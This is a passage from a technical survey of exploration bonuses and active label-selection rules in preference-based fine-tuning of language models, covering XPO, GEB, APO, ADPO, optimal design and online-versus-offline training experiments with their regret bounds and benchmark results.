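| 0.01 | 0.0004% | 134,000 | 3 × 10^43 | 8 × 10^89 |

At β = 0.01, each wasted round adds about 0.375 to the regret, so 134,000 of them add about 50,000. The bound is vastly larger than that. It guarantees that regret eventually grows slowly, but a single round can't add more than 2, so regret after T rounds is trivially at most 2T. For small β, the bound is worse than 2T for any number of rounds a developer could run.

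Wu and colleagues leave open whether the exponential factor is necessary. Some exponential factor is necessary for their method, because it can fail on the two-response example. But that example only requires a factor of about exp(1/(8β)), so the true exponent could be far smaller than the one in their bound.

Nor does the theorem show that sampling from the current policy helps. Wu and colleagues also prove that a fixed dataset from the starting policy is enough to bring the shortfall down to g with

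(6/β) exp(2/β + 1) × log(N/δ)/g

labels. This contains the same exponential factor as the bound for fresh labels. What the theorems do establish is that, at a moderate β, a developer can leave out the confidence bounds of earlier methods, which are expensive to compute, and keep the same rate of learning.

Their simulations cover this favourable case. Contexts and responses are vectors of five numbers, there are six possible responses, and β is 1 in the main comparison. Over five repeats, the greedy policy's regret grew at nearly the same rate as that of methods that allow for uncertainty, and ended slightly higher. Further runs used values of β down to 1/3. With so few responses and such a strong penalty, no response can become rare enough to test the failure that Xie and colleagues describe.

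### Optimism

Optimism is a standard principle in reinforcement learning. Of the explanations that fit the data, the learner acts on the one that allows the best result. The learner does well if that explanation is right, and otherwise tries something that does worse than expected, which produces new labels that rule the explanation out.

XPO is Xie and colleagues' way of doing this without a separate reward model. It minimises the DPO loss plus

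α × sum of log π(y′|x) over all comparison responses y′ so far

where α sets the strength of the bonus. The extra term lowers the probability of responses that the starting policy gave. It may not be obvious why that amounts to optimism about rewards, but the formula behind DPO, rearranged, provides the link:

r(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) = V(x)

V(x) equals β log Z(x) and is the highest value any policy can reach on the penalised objective for that context. Averaging both sides over responses from the starting policy shows that the less probability a policy gives those responses, the more V exceeds the starting policy's average reward. The bonus therefore favours reward estimates under which the starting policy can be improved a lot.

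In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, the true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 give V = 0.64. The starting policy's average reward is 0.11, so the difference is 0.53. If C won one of its two comparisons with A, the best estimate of C's reward would be 0, and the difference would be only 0.24. DPO alone would choose that estimate and make C rarer. With a large enough α, XPO would choose a reward of 2 for C and collect more labels on it.

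In the two-response example, XPO leaves the starting policy after one round. The DPO loss is still tied, but the bonus favours the optimal policy because it gives b almost no probability. After that, the pairs mostly compare a with b, and a wins 62% of the time. If a loses several early comparisons, the learner may go back to the starting policy. Each further pair of b against b adds to the bonus until the learner tries a again.

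### What XPO guarantees

After T rounds, the best of XPO's policies has a shortfall of at most order

(V_max + R) e^(2R) × √(C_cov log|Π| / T)

leaving out logarithms of T and of the failure probability. R is the highest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of candidate policies, and V_max/β limits how far the logarithm of any candidate's probabilities can be from the starting policy's. No factor here grows exponentially with 1/β as long as V_max stays moderate. The exponential factor in R remains, and it comes from the cost of a weak comparison response.

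C_cov, the coverability coefficient, replaces the coverage of the starting policy. It measures how well the best possible sampling distribution would cover every candidate policy. In the two-response example, sampling each response half the time gives a coverage figure of at most 2, whereas the starting policy's is about 268,000 for β = 0.01.

Coverability can still be very large. If the candidate policies include one for every possible response, C_cov equals the number of responses, and the learner may have to try them all. XPO can find rare good responses quickly only when the candidate policies have enough in common that a few samples provide information about many of them.

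The theorem also assumes that the developer finds the exact minimum of the loss in each round. With the bonus, the loss is generally not convex, so training may end in a poor local minimum. Xie and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as β approaches zero, where the theoretical gains are largest.

### The XPO experiment

Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model for three rounds with β = 0.1 and a judge model. The following table compares the resulting model with one trained by DPO on the same number of responses, and with an existing model trained on the best and worst of eight responses per prompt, which required four times as many responses. The figures are percentages. Arena-Hard contains difficult user requests, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems.

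| Benchmark | Before training | DPO | XPO | Best and worst of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 9.1 | 27.3 | 29.4 | 31.7 |
| Arena-Hard | 9.4 | 24.9 | 27.2 | 23.1 |
| GSM8K | 73.5 | 72.9 | 76.0 | 78.6 |
| TruthfulQA | 53.4 | 61.8 | 59.7 | 62.2 |

XPO led DPO by about two points on both chat benchmarks, but it was slightly behind on both after the first round. Xie and colleagues warn that separate training runs can differ by three to four points. XPO beat DPO on all five academic benchmarks in the main results but trailed it on all four in the appendix.

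The experiment drew both responses from the current policy, although the theorem requires one from a fixed policy such as the starting policy. Xie and colleagues note that drawing both from the current policy can make exploration fail when β is small, even if the starting policy has good coverage. The theorem also allows some other choices, including a policy picked at random from all the policies so far.

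Two other groups published similar bonuses at almost the same time: VPO (value-incentivized preference optimization) and SELM (self-exploring language models). According to Xie and colleagues, SELM had no bound on the number of samples. VPO had one for rewards that are linear in known features, but that bound grows exponentially with the penalty parameter, so it does not remove the problem that XPO addresses.

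### A bonus that cancels out

Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, argue that the usual theoretical form of the bonus does not produce optimism. In that form, which they attribute to VPO and SELM, the developer fits a reward that explains the labels and makes V as large as possible.

However, adding 10 to every reward raises V by 10 without affecting the fit to the labels or the resulting policy. The learner can therefore make the bonus arbitrarily large without changing its estimate of any untried response. Li and colleagues prove that fitting with and without this bonus gives the same set of policies.

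Under some other penalties, the bonus does harm. Forward KL averages over responses from the starting policy π₀ instead of the trained policy π, so the bonus becomes the average of log(π/π₀) over responses from π₀. That average is highest when the two policies are identical, so the bonus pushes the trained policy toward the starting one.

XPO's published formula avoids the objection because it contains V minus the average reward of the starting policy, and adding 10 to every reward leaves this difference unchanged. The difference equals β × KL(π₀, π), which grows as the policy moves away from the starting policy. Li and colleagues agree that the bonuses in XPO, SELM and VPO work as implemented, which they attribute to approximations.

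Li and colleagues' fix, the General Exploratory Bonus (GEB), adds to the reward a term that depends on the starting policy and offsets the pull towards it. They require the bonus to favour a response more strongly the less probable it is under the starting policy. Under the KL penalty, their three versions average −π(y|x), 1/π(y|x) or arctanh(1 − π(y|x)) over responses from the starting policy. XPO and SELM fit the same scheme with −log π(y|x). In practice, Li and colleagues apply the bonus only to rejected responses, so that it does not make preferred ones less likely. Their theorem proves which way the bonus pushes but does not bound the number of labels.

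Two models were trained for three rounds, with a reward model as the judge. The table gives percentage win rates against the untrained model under the KL penalty.

| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| Bonus in its theoretical form | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| SELM | 77.6 | 74.2 |
| XPO | 79.7 | 72.4 |
| VPO | 78.6 | 71.6 |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7 to 81.0 | 74.3 to 75.0 |

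The theoretical form gave the same results as plain DPO, as expected from the proof. Each of the three older bonuses improved one model's results and worsened the other's, by less than the variation between runs that Xie and colleagues report. GEB scored 1.2 to 2.6 points higher than DPO on both models. It hardly changed the variety of the text. The share of distinct three-word sequences was 63.5% with DPO and between 63.2% and 64.0% with GEB.

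A second experiment is closer to the situation the theory addresses. Li and colleagues took 17,000 mathematics problems and removed those that a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model could solve within two attempts, which left 12,000 that the model rarely answers correctly. They trained on pairs of one correct and one wrong answer and measured how often at least one of 16 attempts was correct. On OlympiadBench, DPO reached 57.8% and the GEB versions 64.6% to 65.8%. On the 2025 AIME competition, DPO reached 23.2% and the GEB versions 28.2% to 29.5%. These gains are much larger than those on general chat, which suggests that a bonus helps mainly when good responses are rare. The comparison leaves out XPO, SELM and VPO, so it does not show whether the new formula was needed.

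### A bonus based on past comparisons

None of these bonuses keeps track of how much the labels have already taught the learner about a particular kind of response. Zhang and colleagues argue that a policy may therefore give up on a kind of response after a few unfavourable labels and take many rounds to correct the mistake. For a pair whose features differ by z, the allowance for uncertainty in their method, DEPO, is

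γ √(zᵀM⁻¹z)

where γ is a scale factor and M is a running total of the feature differences in past pairs, λI + Σ zₛzₛᵀ. With a single feature and λ = 1, a pair that differs by 1 has an allowance of γ before any labels, and of γ/10 after 99 pairs with the same difference.

In the two-response example, pairs of b against b have z = 0 and leave M unchanged, so the allowance for a against b would correctly stay at its maximum through 134,000 uninformative labels. But the version for language models calculates allowances only for pairs already in the dataset, and in this example those allowances are all zero. Any push towards a would have to come from the rest of the bonus.

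Zhang and colleagues' improved regret bound requires pairs to vary in every feature direction, a condition that barely holds where exploration matters most. In the example with β = 0.01, the average squared difference at the start is about 0.000007. DEPO's gains over POPO, described earlier, provide little evidence about whether the allowance finds rare responses.

### Finding only the best response

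The regret in Wu and colleagues' theorem measures how quickly the learner recovers the whole optimal policy, including the exact probability of each mediocre response. A developer who uses the learned reward to pick one answer doesn't need to recover the whole policy. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) counts only the reward lost by choosing the greedy response instead of the best one.

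Under this measure, a learner can stop once it has identified the best response. Suppose the best response has a reward 1 higher than the second-best and wins 73% of comparisons with it. A majority vote picks the wrong response 4.8% of the time after 11 comparisons, 0.02% of the time after 51, and about once in 2.5 million after 101. Between 11 and 101 comparisons, the standard error of the estimated reward gap falls only from 0.68 to 0.22, so a learner that needs the exact probabilities has to go on reducing that error.

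Kang proves that with n labelled pairs from the starting policy, the expected loss is at most a constant times e^(−cn). Dividing the loss by ten therefore takes a fixed number of extra labels, whereas under the bound for the whole policy it takes ten times as many labels. For labels collected during training, Kang proves that the total loss stays below a fixed limit however many rounds there are. Kang's method builds on that of Wu and colleagues but draws all the responses from the current policy. The proof also covers the equivalent form of online DPO.

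This does not contradict the exponential failure either. Part of Kang's bound on the total loss grows as exp(8B/β) for pairs, where B is the largest distance between any response's reward and the starting policy's average reward. With B = 0.5, this factor is about 55 at β = 1 and about 2 × 10^17 at β = 0.1. It arises because the proof converts from the starting policy to the current one for both responses. The bound for a fixed dataset does not contain this factor, but the rate c becomes very small if the starting policy rarely gives the best response. Kang's theorems explain why greedy methods can be fast, but not why fresh labels would be better than fixed ones, because the bound for fresh labels is looser.

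The proof's main assumption is that the best response beats every other by a clear margin, in every context and under every candidate reward function. This is plausible for a short list of distinct options. In free text, however, changing one word of the best answer often produces another that is nearly as good. Choosing the slightly worse answer would reduce the reward only slightly, but the proof does not cover that case.

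Kang tested the idea on the same kind of problem as Wu and colleagues, with six responses that the starting policy gave equally often. The chosen problem had a margin of at least 0.27 in all 20,000 contexts. The loss per round, averaged over 50 runs, fell almost to zero well before round 100 with β at 1, 1/2 and 1/3. An exponential curve fitted the decline better than one proportional to 1/n with fixed datasets of up to 1,000 pairs. One candidate reward in these tests ranked all responses equally, which breaks the margin condition, so learning can evidently be fast even when the theorem does not strictly apply.

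### Preferences without a single reward

Everything so far assumes that each response has a reward, which rules out circular preferences such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Without that assumption, the usual goal is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time after accounting for both sides' KL penalties.

Exploration is harder here because the learner has to find good opponents as well as good responses. If A beats B but loses to C, and the starting policy almost never gives C, the labels show only that A beats B. A then looks like the best choice unless the learner compares it with the responses of an opponent that gives C.

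Nan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, extend the exponential failure to this setting. They study INPO, a method that repeatedly updates the policy from comparisons between its own responses. On some problems, it stays a constant distance from the equilibrium with a probability of at least 1 − δ as long as

4n(T + 1) ≤ δ exp(1/(4β))

where n is the number of samples per round. With δ = ½, this allows about 18 samples at β = 0.05 and 9 billion at β = 0.01.

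Wu and colleagues also prove logarithmic regret for the greedy policy in this setting, and the two results are compatible in the same way as before. The constant in their bound grows as exp(9/β) and is about 130,000 even at β = 1.

Nan and colleagues' remedy, ENPO, trains a separate explorer policy to find opponents against which the current policy's performance is still uncertain, then compares the explorer's responses with those of earlier policies. ENPO also adds a likelihood term to the loss, which makes the learner's own recent responses more likely, whereas XPO's term makes the comparison responses less likely. ENPO's term is meant to keep the updates stable while the explorer policy explores.

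ENPO's regret bound does not grow exponentially with 1/β, and the method does not require fitting a preference model or solving for an equilibrium in each round. A second version achieves logarithmic regret, but its optimisation steps are harder to carry out. For language models, Nan and colleagues replace the explorer's training objective with a simpler one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained this way outperformed the reward-based and equilibrium-based methods they compared it with, using the same amount of compute. As with XPO, the guarantee does not cover the simplified version used in the benchmarks.

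## Rules for choosing which comparisons to label

Generating two responses usually costs much less than having a person compare them, so developers can generate many pairs and pay for labels on only some. Muldrew, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, add this choice to the collection loop. In each round, they generate pairs for a large batch of prompts, score every pair with a selection rule and buy labels for the highest-scoring ones. They then train again from the starting policy on all the labels so far. Unlike the exploration bonuses of XPO and similar methods, a selection rule does not directly change which responses the policy gives, so it can't select a good response that the policy never generates.

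### Rules that score one pair at a time

Muldrew and colleagues first score prompts by the policy's predictive entropy, the average of

−log π(y|x)

over responses y drawn from π. The entropy is high when the policy spreads its probability over many responses. In the three-response example, it is 0.36 for the starting policy and 0.93 for the improved one, and the maximum is log 3, or 1.10. A few samples are enough to estimate it. But a prompt with a hundred equally good answers can have a high entropy even though comparing those answers would teach the model little.

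Other rules use the estimated margin between two responses,

|r̂(x,y₁) − r̂(x,y₂)|

where r̂ is the current reward estimate. The small-margin rule labels the pairs that the reward model considers closest to a tie. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, call this entropy sampling, because the entropy of the predicted label is highest at 50%. That is a different quantity from the entropy of the policy's responses.

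Muldrew and colleagues prefer the largest margins instead, although *CoAct* (2026) attributes the small-margin rule to them. They point out that DPO weights the update for a pair by σ(r̂(x,y⁻) − r̂(x,y⁺)), which is largest when the model confidently predicted the wrong preference. If the model predicts a gap of 3, the weight is 0.95 when the label contradicts the prediction and 0.05 when it confirms it. A predicted tie has a weight of 0.5, so the average weight for these pairs is higher only if the model is wrong on more than half of them. Muldrew and colleagues expect the rule to help early in training, when such mistakes are common. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) tests a similar combination of entropy and margin against random choice.

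A small margin can mean that the model has seen few labels on similar responses. It can also mean that it has seen many, and that the two responses really are about equally good, in which case another label adds little. Training several reward models helps to tell these situations apart. Pace, Schölkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, train each model on a different resample of the data and score a pair by the largest disagreement between any two of them:

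max |Pᵢ(y₁ preferred to y₂) − Pⱼ(y₁ preferred to y₂)|

If two models both predict 50%, the score is 0. If one predicts 10% and the other 90%, the score is 0.8, although the average prediction is still 50%. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) uses expected information gain as its criterion, which also differs between these two cases. For an ensemble, it is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. It is 0 bits when both models predict 50% and 0.53 bits when they predict 10% and 90%.

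### Optimal design

If a developer scores each pair separately, the highest-scoring pairs may be near-copies of one another. Optimal design avoids this by scoring a batch as a whole. With linear rewards and several features, the information from all the labels adds up to a matrix

M = Σ p̂(1 − p̂) zzᵀ

where z is the feature difference of a pair and p̂ the estimated chance that its first response wins. The two most common criteria are:

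- **D-optimal design** makes the determinant of M as large as possible. This minimises the volume of the region in which the true weights plausibly lie.
- **G-optimal design**, which Kim and colleagues adapted to preferences, makes the largest value of zᵀM⁻¹z as small as possible. This is approximately the variance of the estimated reward gap for a pair with feature difference z.

Adding one more pair multiplies the determinant by 1 + p̂(1 − p̂)zᵀM⁻¹z. A developer who builds a D-optimal batch one pair at a time therefore favors pairs whose labels are hard to predict and whose reward gaps are uncertain. Kiefer and Wolfowitz proved in 1960 that both criteria lead to the same design if one leaves out the factor p̂(1 − p̂) and can divide the labels among the pairs in any proportion.

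For a neural reward model, Shen and colleagues use the last hidden layer's outputs as features. They recommend D-optimal design because it doesn't require choosing in advance which predictions matter.

### Three pairs, three choices

Suppose the developer can afford one label and has three candidate pairs. The allowance is the largest plausible error in the estimated reward gap.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Allowance | Plausible gaps | Plausible win rates |
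|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 to 5.0 | 73% to 99% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.1 to 0.3 | 48% to 57% |
| 3 | 0.8 | 1.2 | −0.4 to 2.0 | 40% to 88% |

The small-margin rule picks pair 2, whose gap is already known to within 0.2. A rule based only on the allowance picks pair 1, where there is little doubt about which response is better. A rule based on disagreement about win rates picks pair 3 if the reward models span the plausible range. The D-optimal rule also picks pair 3, because p̂(1 − p̂) times the squared allowance is 0.31 for that pair, compared with 0.18 for pair 1 and 0.01 for pair 2.

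### APO: labelling the most uncertain pair

Choosing prompts at random can leave out one that matters. *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF* (Das, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with N prompts and two responses to each, where the first response is always better. The feature difference between the responses is (1, 0) for every prompt except one, for which it is (−½, √3/2). The true weights are α(½, √3/2), so the first response scores α/2 higher on every prompt. With α set to 2 log(N − 1), each label is correct with probability 1 − 1/N.

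If 100 labels are collected on prompts chosen at random from 10,000, there is a 98% chance that every label is correct and none concerns the unusual prompt. In that case, the best-fitting weight vector no longer than the true one is (α, 0). It ranks the two responses to the unusual prompt in the wrong order, for a loss of α/2, or 9.2. One correct label on the unusual prompt and one on any other would have been enough to recover the true weights exactly.

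The result concerns the loss on the worst prompt, and the average loss over all prompts is only 0.0009. The construction also needs far more prompts than labels, which is realistic for a chatbot but not for a small, fixed set of tasks.

Das and colleagues' method, active preference optimization (APO), chooses the prompt and both responses:

1. Fit the weights θ̂ to the labels so far by maximum likelihood.
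2. For every prompt and every pair of responses to it, calculate √(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = λI + M, M covers the pairs already labelled, and λ is a small constant.
3. Label the pair with the highest value.

After T labels, APO averages the estimates from all rounds and returns the response that ranks highest under this average. In the example, a label on an ordinary prompt gives no information about the second feature, so APO would choose the unusual prompt next.

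If the length of θ is bounded, and leaving out logarithms, the loss on the worst prompt is at most of order

d√(κ/T)

where d is the number of features and κ is the largest value of 1/σ′ over all possible reward gaps. Halving the loss thus takes about four times as many labels. The proof rests on the fact that no pair is ever more uncertain than the one APO chooses. The loss on a prompt depends on the uncertainty about a single pair, consisting of the best response and the one that the final policy gives. That pair was a candidate in every round, so its uncertainty falls at least as fast as that of the chosen pairs.

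κ grows exponentially with the range of rewards, and Das and colleagues believe that the factor √κ is unavoidable when the loss is measured in rewards. APO's score for a candidate leaves out how predictable its label is, so among the three pairs in the table it would pick pair 1.

The version for language models chooses from a pool of existing pairs and omits the factor p̂(1 − p̂) from H to save computation. It selects the highest-scoring pairs in batches and updates the scores only between batches, so near-copies of one uncertain pair can fill a batch.

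### Active queries: skipping a label when the model is confident

In other settings, prompts arrive one at a time, and the learner decides only whether to ask for a label, as in AURORA, the method of Sekhari and colleagues. Ji, He and Gu (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries*, propose a version for rewards that are linear in known features. For each prompt, the learner draws a comparison response at random, then finds the response whose estimated lead over it, plus an allowance for uncertainty, is highest. If the uncertainty about this pair is below a threshold, the learner gives that response without asking for a label. Otherwise, it draws a response from the current policy, asks for a label and updates the policy.

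The threshold depends on Δ, the smallest reward gap between the best response to any prompt and a worse one. It is low enough that, when the learner skips a label, its response falls short of the best by less than Δ. A worse response would fall short by at least Δ, so the learner must have given the best one. Only the labelled rounds add to the regret, and their number is limited because each such label noticeably reduces the remaining uncertainty. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bounds are

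regret ≤ d²/Δ

labels ≤ d²/Δ²

With d = 10 and Δ = 0.1, the second bound is 10,000 labels, regardless of how many prompts arrive. AURORA's bound is larger by a factor of the number of possible responses cubed. However, setting the threshold requires knowing Δ in advance. The label bound also leaves out a factor of κ², which is about 90 if reward gaps go up to 2.

The version for language models, active direct preference optimization (ADPO), replaces the uncertainty with the estimated margin. If the margin is below 1.5, ADPO collects a label. If it is higher, the model's predicted probability for the favored response is at least 82%, and ADPO trains on that prediction as if it were a label. (The published formula has the inequality reversed, but the paper's description and label counts fit the rule given here.) ADPO would therefore not collect a label for pair 1 in the table, although that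 pair has the largest uncertainty of the three. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their proof doesn't cover ADPO.

The experiments used a 7-billion-parameter model and a fixed dataset of 62,000 pairs. The label counts are the number of existing labels each method used, and the scores are percentages on six benchmarks.

| Method | Labels used | All six | TruthfulQA | Other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
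| Before training | 0 | 57.3 | 40.4 | 60.7 |
| DPO, stopped early | 35,700 | 58.6 | 41.4 | 62.0 |
| DPO | 62,000 | 58.7 | 41.9 | 62.0 |
| ADPO | 32,000 | 59.0 | 45.5 | 61.7 |

ADPO used about half as many labels as DPO and had a slightly higher average. But DPO's average barely fell when training stopped after 35,700 labels, so most of the reduction in labels did not require a selection rule. ADPO's lead comes entirely from TruthfulQA. When Ji and colleagues dropped the confident pairs instead of training on the model's predictions, the average was at most 58.5, with 38,000 to 43,000 labels. The gain in this test therefore seems to come from training on the model's own predictions, which cannot correct its confident mistakes.

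### Getting the sign of every preference right

Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, start from a pool of pairs and aim to predict which response is better in every one. For this purpose, the exact size of a reward gap doesn't matter, only its sign. A pair is settled once its plausible gaps are all positive or all negative, and their rule labels the pair with the highest value of

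allowance − |estimated gap|

For the three pairs in the table, this gives −1.0, 0.1 and 0.4, so the rule picks pair 3. Zhao and Jun call the method greedy because it takes the highest-scoring pair at each step without planning ahead. This use of "greedy" is unrelated to the greedy policy or the greedy response.

They compare it with a rule like APO's on a problem with d pairs, each of which depends on a feature of its own. The reward gap is 1 for all pairs except one, where it is a small number ε. Settling that pair takes on the order of 1/ε² labels. A rule that always labels the most uncertain pair spreads its labels almost evenly, so all the other pairs receive about as many. Zhao and Jun's rule leaves a pair alone once it is settled. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the numbers of labels are

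most uncertain pair: d/ε²

Zhao and Jun's rule: d + 1/ε²

With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200. Half of the 200 go to a pair where the wrong choice would lower the reward by only 0.1. With ε = 0.01, about 99% of the labels would go to a pair where the wrong choice would lower it by 0.01. A developer who wants a good policy may prefer to leave such a pair undecided. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should rank all the responses correctly, not just identify the best.

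The general bound applies to a more elaborate method, which plans its labels in rounds and removes settled pairs after each round. It needs fewer labels for easy problems, because the number depends on the pairs at hand. If reward gaps are moderate, the main term in the bound is close to the minimum number of labels that any method needs. If the gaps go up to 5, that term can be about 19 times the lower bound. The method also has to label all its chosen pairs a second time at the end, because the confidence bound does not hold if earlier labels influenced which pairs it selected.

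Zhao and Jun also show how the small-margin rule can fail. They created 100 artificial pairs with 15 features, in which the 40 pairs with small margins all differed along a single direction. The rule mostly selected those pairs, so the labels gave little information about the other directions. It settled far fewer pairs than any other method in the test, including random choice. On real preference data, it started slowly but almost caught up with their greedy rule, while D-optimal design did well at first and then improved little.

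### Choosing among whole trajectories

In a task with many steps, the learner needs policies that produce trajectories before it can choose two to compare. Finding the two policies whose trajectories would be most informative is computationally intractable in general. Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this search by exploring at random, much as in Thompson sampling. Their method draws reward weights around the current estimate and trains a policy for these weights with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, so different draws lead to different behaviour.

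Their full method separates collecting trajectories from labelling them:

1. Draw reward weights, train a policy for them, and pair one of its trajectories with one from a policy trained on the latest reward estimate.
2. Repeat without asking for labels until labelling every pair would multiply the determinant of the design matrix by a set factor. This matrix is V = λI + Σ zzᵀ, where z is the difference between the features of two trajectories, added up over all steps.
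3. Choose pairs one at a time, each time taking the one that increases the determinant most. Stop when the determinant is as large as it would be with one label on every pair.
4. Ask for the chosen labels, all at once if that is convenient, and refit the reward.

Suppose nine pairs differ by 1 in one feature and a tenth pair differs by 1 in another. With λ = 1 and no earlier labels, labeling each pair once gives a determinant of 10 × 2 = 20. Four labels on the first nine pairs and three on the tenth give 5 × 4 = 20, so seven labels achieve the same determinant as ten. The method may select the same pair several times, which only helps if the answers are independent, for example because they come from different people.

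The number of batches grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds T. With ten features, 10,000 rounds and a factor of 2 in step 2, the bound is about 100 batches if trajectory features have a length of at most 1. People can label a whole batch in parallel, and batching increases the regret bound by only a constant factor. Leaving out logarithms, that bound is

√(κd³T)

The theorem doesn't guarantee fewer labels, because Sekhari and colleagues' lower bound on the number of questions still applies in the worst case.

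Schlaginhaufen and colleagues found that optimal design reduced the number of labels needed in a simulated task where a cart has to balance a pole. All the versions they tested used at most 150 labels and performed about as well as a policy trained on the task's true reward function. But the task is easy, and the labels came from the true reward function rather than from human judges.

### Better estimates and better policies

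Most of these rules are designed to make the reward estimate accurate, which does not guarantee a good policy. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Estimates of −3, 1 and 2 are far off for A but still rank C first. Estimates of 0, 1.6 and 1.5 have much smaller errors but rank B first, so a developer who always uses the response with the highest estimated reward gets a true reward of 1 instead of 2.

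Pace and colleagues therefore choose comparisons that help to settle which policy is best. They train one policy for each plausible reward function, simulate trajectories from these policies, and ask about the pair on which the reward models disagree most. In a simulation of sepsis treatment, this method needed 225 labels to come within 20 points of the best policy on a 100-point scale, while choosing pairs only to reduce uncertainty about the reward needed 642. On a running robot, the two methods needed 50 and 71 labels. However, the second method could choose only from recorded trajectories, which may explain part of the difference. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), which uses D-optimal design to choose both conversations and labellers, finds that even with well-chosen data, a policy trained without a pessimistic allowance for errors in the reward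 estimate can stay a constant distance from the best one.

The uncertainty estimates are a further weak point. With linear rewards and known features, a learner can calculate them from the design matrix. For large networks, developers have to approximate:

- Shen and colleagues treat the last layer's inputs as known features, although training also changes the layers that produce them.
- Pace and colleagues use several reward models, which may all make the same mistake about responses unlike any in the data.
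- *Sample Efficient Preference Alignment in LLMs via Active Exploration* (2023) switches off random parts of the language model and measures how much its predictions vary.
- *ActiveDPO* (2025) has a guarantee for non-linear rewards, but the proof relies on neural tangent kernel theory, which describes very wide networks whose internal features hardly change during training.

A biased judge model adds an error that none of these estimates measures. If the judge favours long answers, for example, comparing a long answer with a short one may give more information about that bias than about what people want. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (Du, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimates the bias together with the reward and counts only the information that remains about human preferences. This reduced average regret by 29.1% compared with a similar design without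 the correction. The paper also shows that the method can do worse than the uncorrected design if it misrepresents the bias.

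## Experiments on fixed and fresh data

Training on the current policy's responses usually changes three things at once: the responses are new, something has to label them, and the run needs more computation because the model generates text as well as learning from it. When all three change, as in Kim and colleagues' runs, the experiment cannot show which one improved the result.

Training on fresh responses doesn't always require new preference labels, because a reward model fitted to a fixed set of labels can score the policy's later responses. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) explains why it is surprising that this helps. Sampling from a policy creates no information about what people prefer, and passing the labels through a reward model can lose information but not add any. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues also prove that online and offline training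 produce the same policy if optimisation is perfect and the reward models can represent exactly the same preferences as the policies.

### The same labels, with and without new responses

In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested fresh responses while keeping the original judgements the same. They used four public datasets of labelled pairs: summaries, helpful answers, harmless answers, and chatbot answers from Chat Arena. An 11-billion-parameter preference model trained on the original labels relabelled every pair in place of the human judge.

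Offline training fitted a 770-million-parameter policy directly to these pairs. Online training first fitted a separate preference model of the same size to them. That model then labelled new pairs from the current policy, 32 per step for 4,000 steps, so the policy trained on 128,000 pairs that the simulated judge never labelled.

Both methods used IPO, a relative of DPO with the loss

(log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) − 1/(2β))²

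With β = 0.1, the policy is trained toward a gap of exactly 5 between the two logarithms, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

Tang and colleagues compared policies at the same KL from the starting policy, not after the same amount of computation. As KL grew, win rates rose, then fell because the policies began to exploit errors in what they had learned about the judge. At a given KL, online training generally did better, and its best policies beat the best offline ones on all four tasks. The lead was larger on summaries and helpfulness. Tang and colleagues tried several learning rates and penalties for offline training, and up to 20,000 steps, but only one group of settings for online training. Too little training on the fixed pairs is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

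They tested five others.

Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run, with its label, and used the collection as a fixed dataset. Training on it in the original order repeats the online run step for step. Training on it in random order did little better than ordinary offline training, except on Chat Arena, where it came close to the online result. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. Because the ordered and shuffled runs used the same pairs, neither coverage (the range of responses in the data) nor the computation spent generating the responses can be the whole explanation for the online advantage. The runs differed in whether the policy trained on each pair at about the time it would have generated it.

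**Response quality.** In the next experiment, both responses came from the final online policy, and the simulated judge labeled them. Offline training on these much better responses barely improved on the starting policy, even though data from a policy so close to the target should be nearly ideal by the coverage measure in the proofs. It may have failed because comparing two excellent responses does not show that the starting policy's usual responses are worse. Pairs that included a response from the starting policy worked better than pairs from two later stages of training, though not clearly better than the original data. A larger difference in quality between the two responses did not help by itself.

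**Classification accuracy.** A policy trained with IPO or DPO can also predict which response a judge prefers. Offline policies were right on 60% to 70% of the original pairs and the separate preference models on 70% to 90%, so online training had a more accurate source of labels. The online policies were right only about half the time, no better than guessing, yet they wrote better responses than the offline policies. Among offline policies, accuracy hardly correlated with the win rate. Better classification alone would therefore not close the gap between offline and online training.

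**Loss function.** Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with supervised training on the preferred response in each pair. Online training kept its lead on two tasks but not on Chat Arena. This shows that the gap does not depend on a loss that contrasts two responses. With supervised training, the shuffled online data did about as well as online training, so here coverage explains most of the difference.

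**Model size.** Policies with 3 billion and 11 billion parameters narrowed the gap only slowly. The gap between online training and training on the shuffled data closed faster on two of three tasks, which suggests that data order may matter less for larger models. Even the largest policy was much smaller than today's leading models, so these results may not apply to them.

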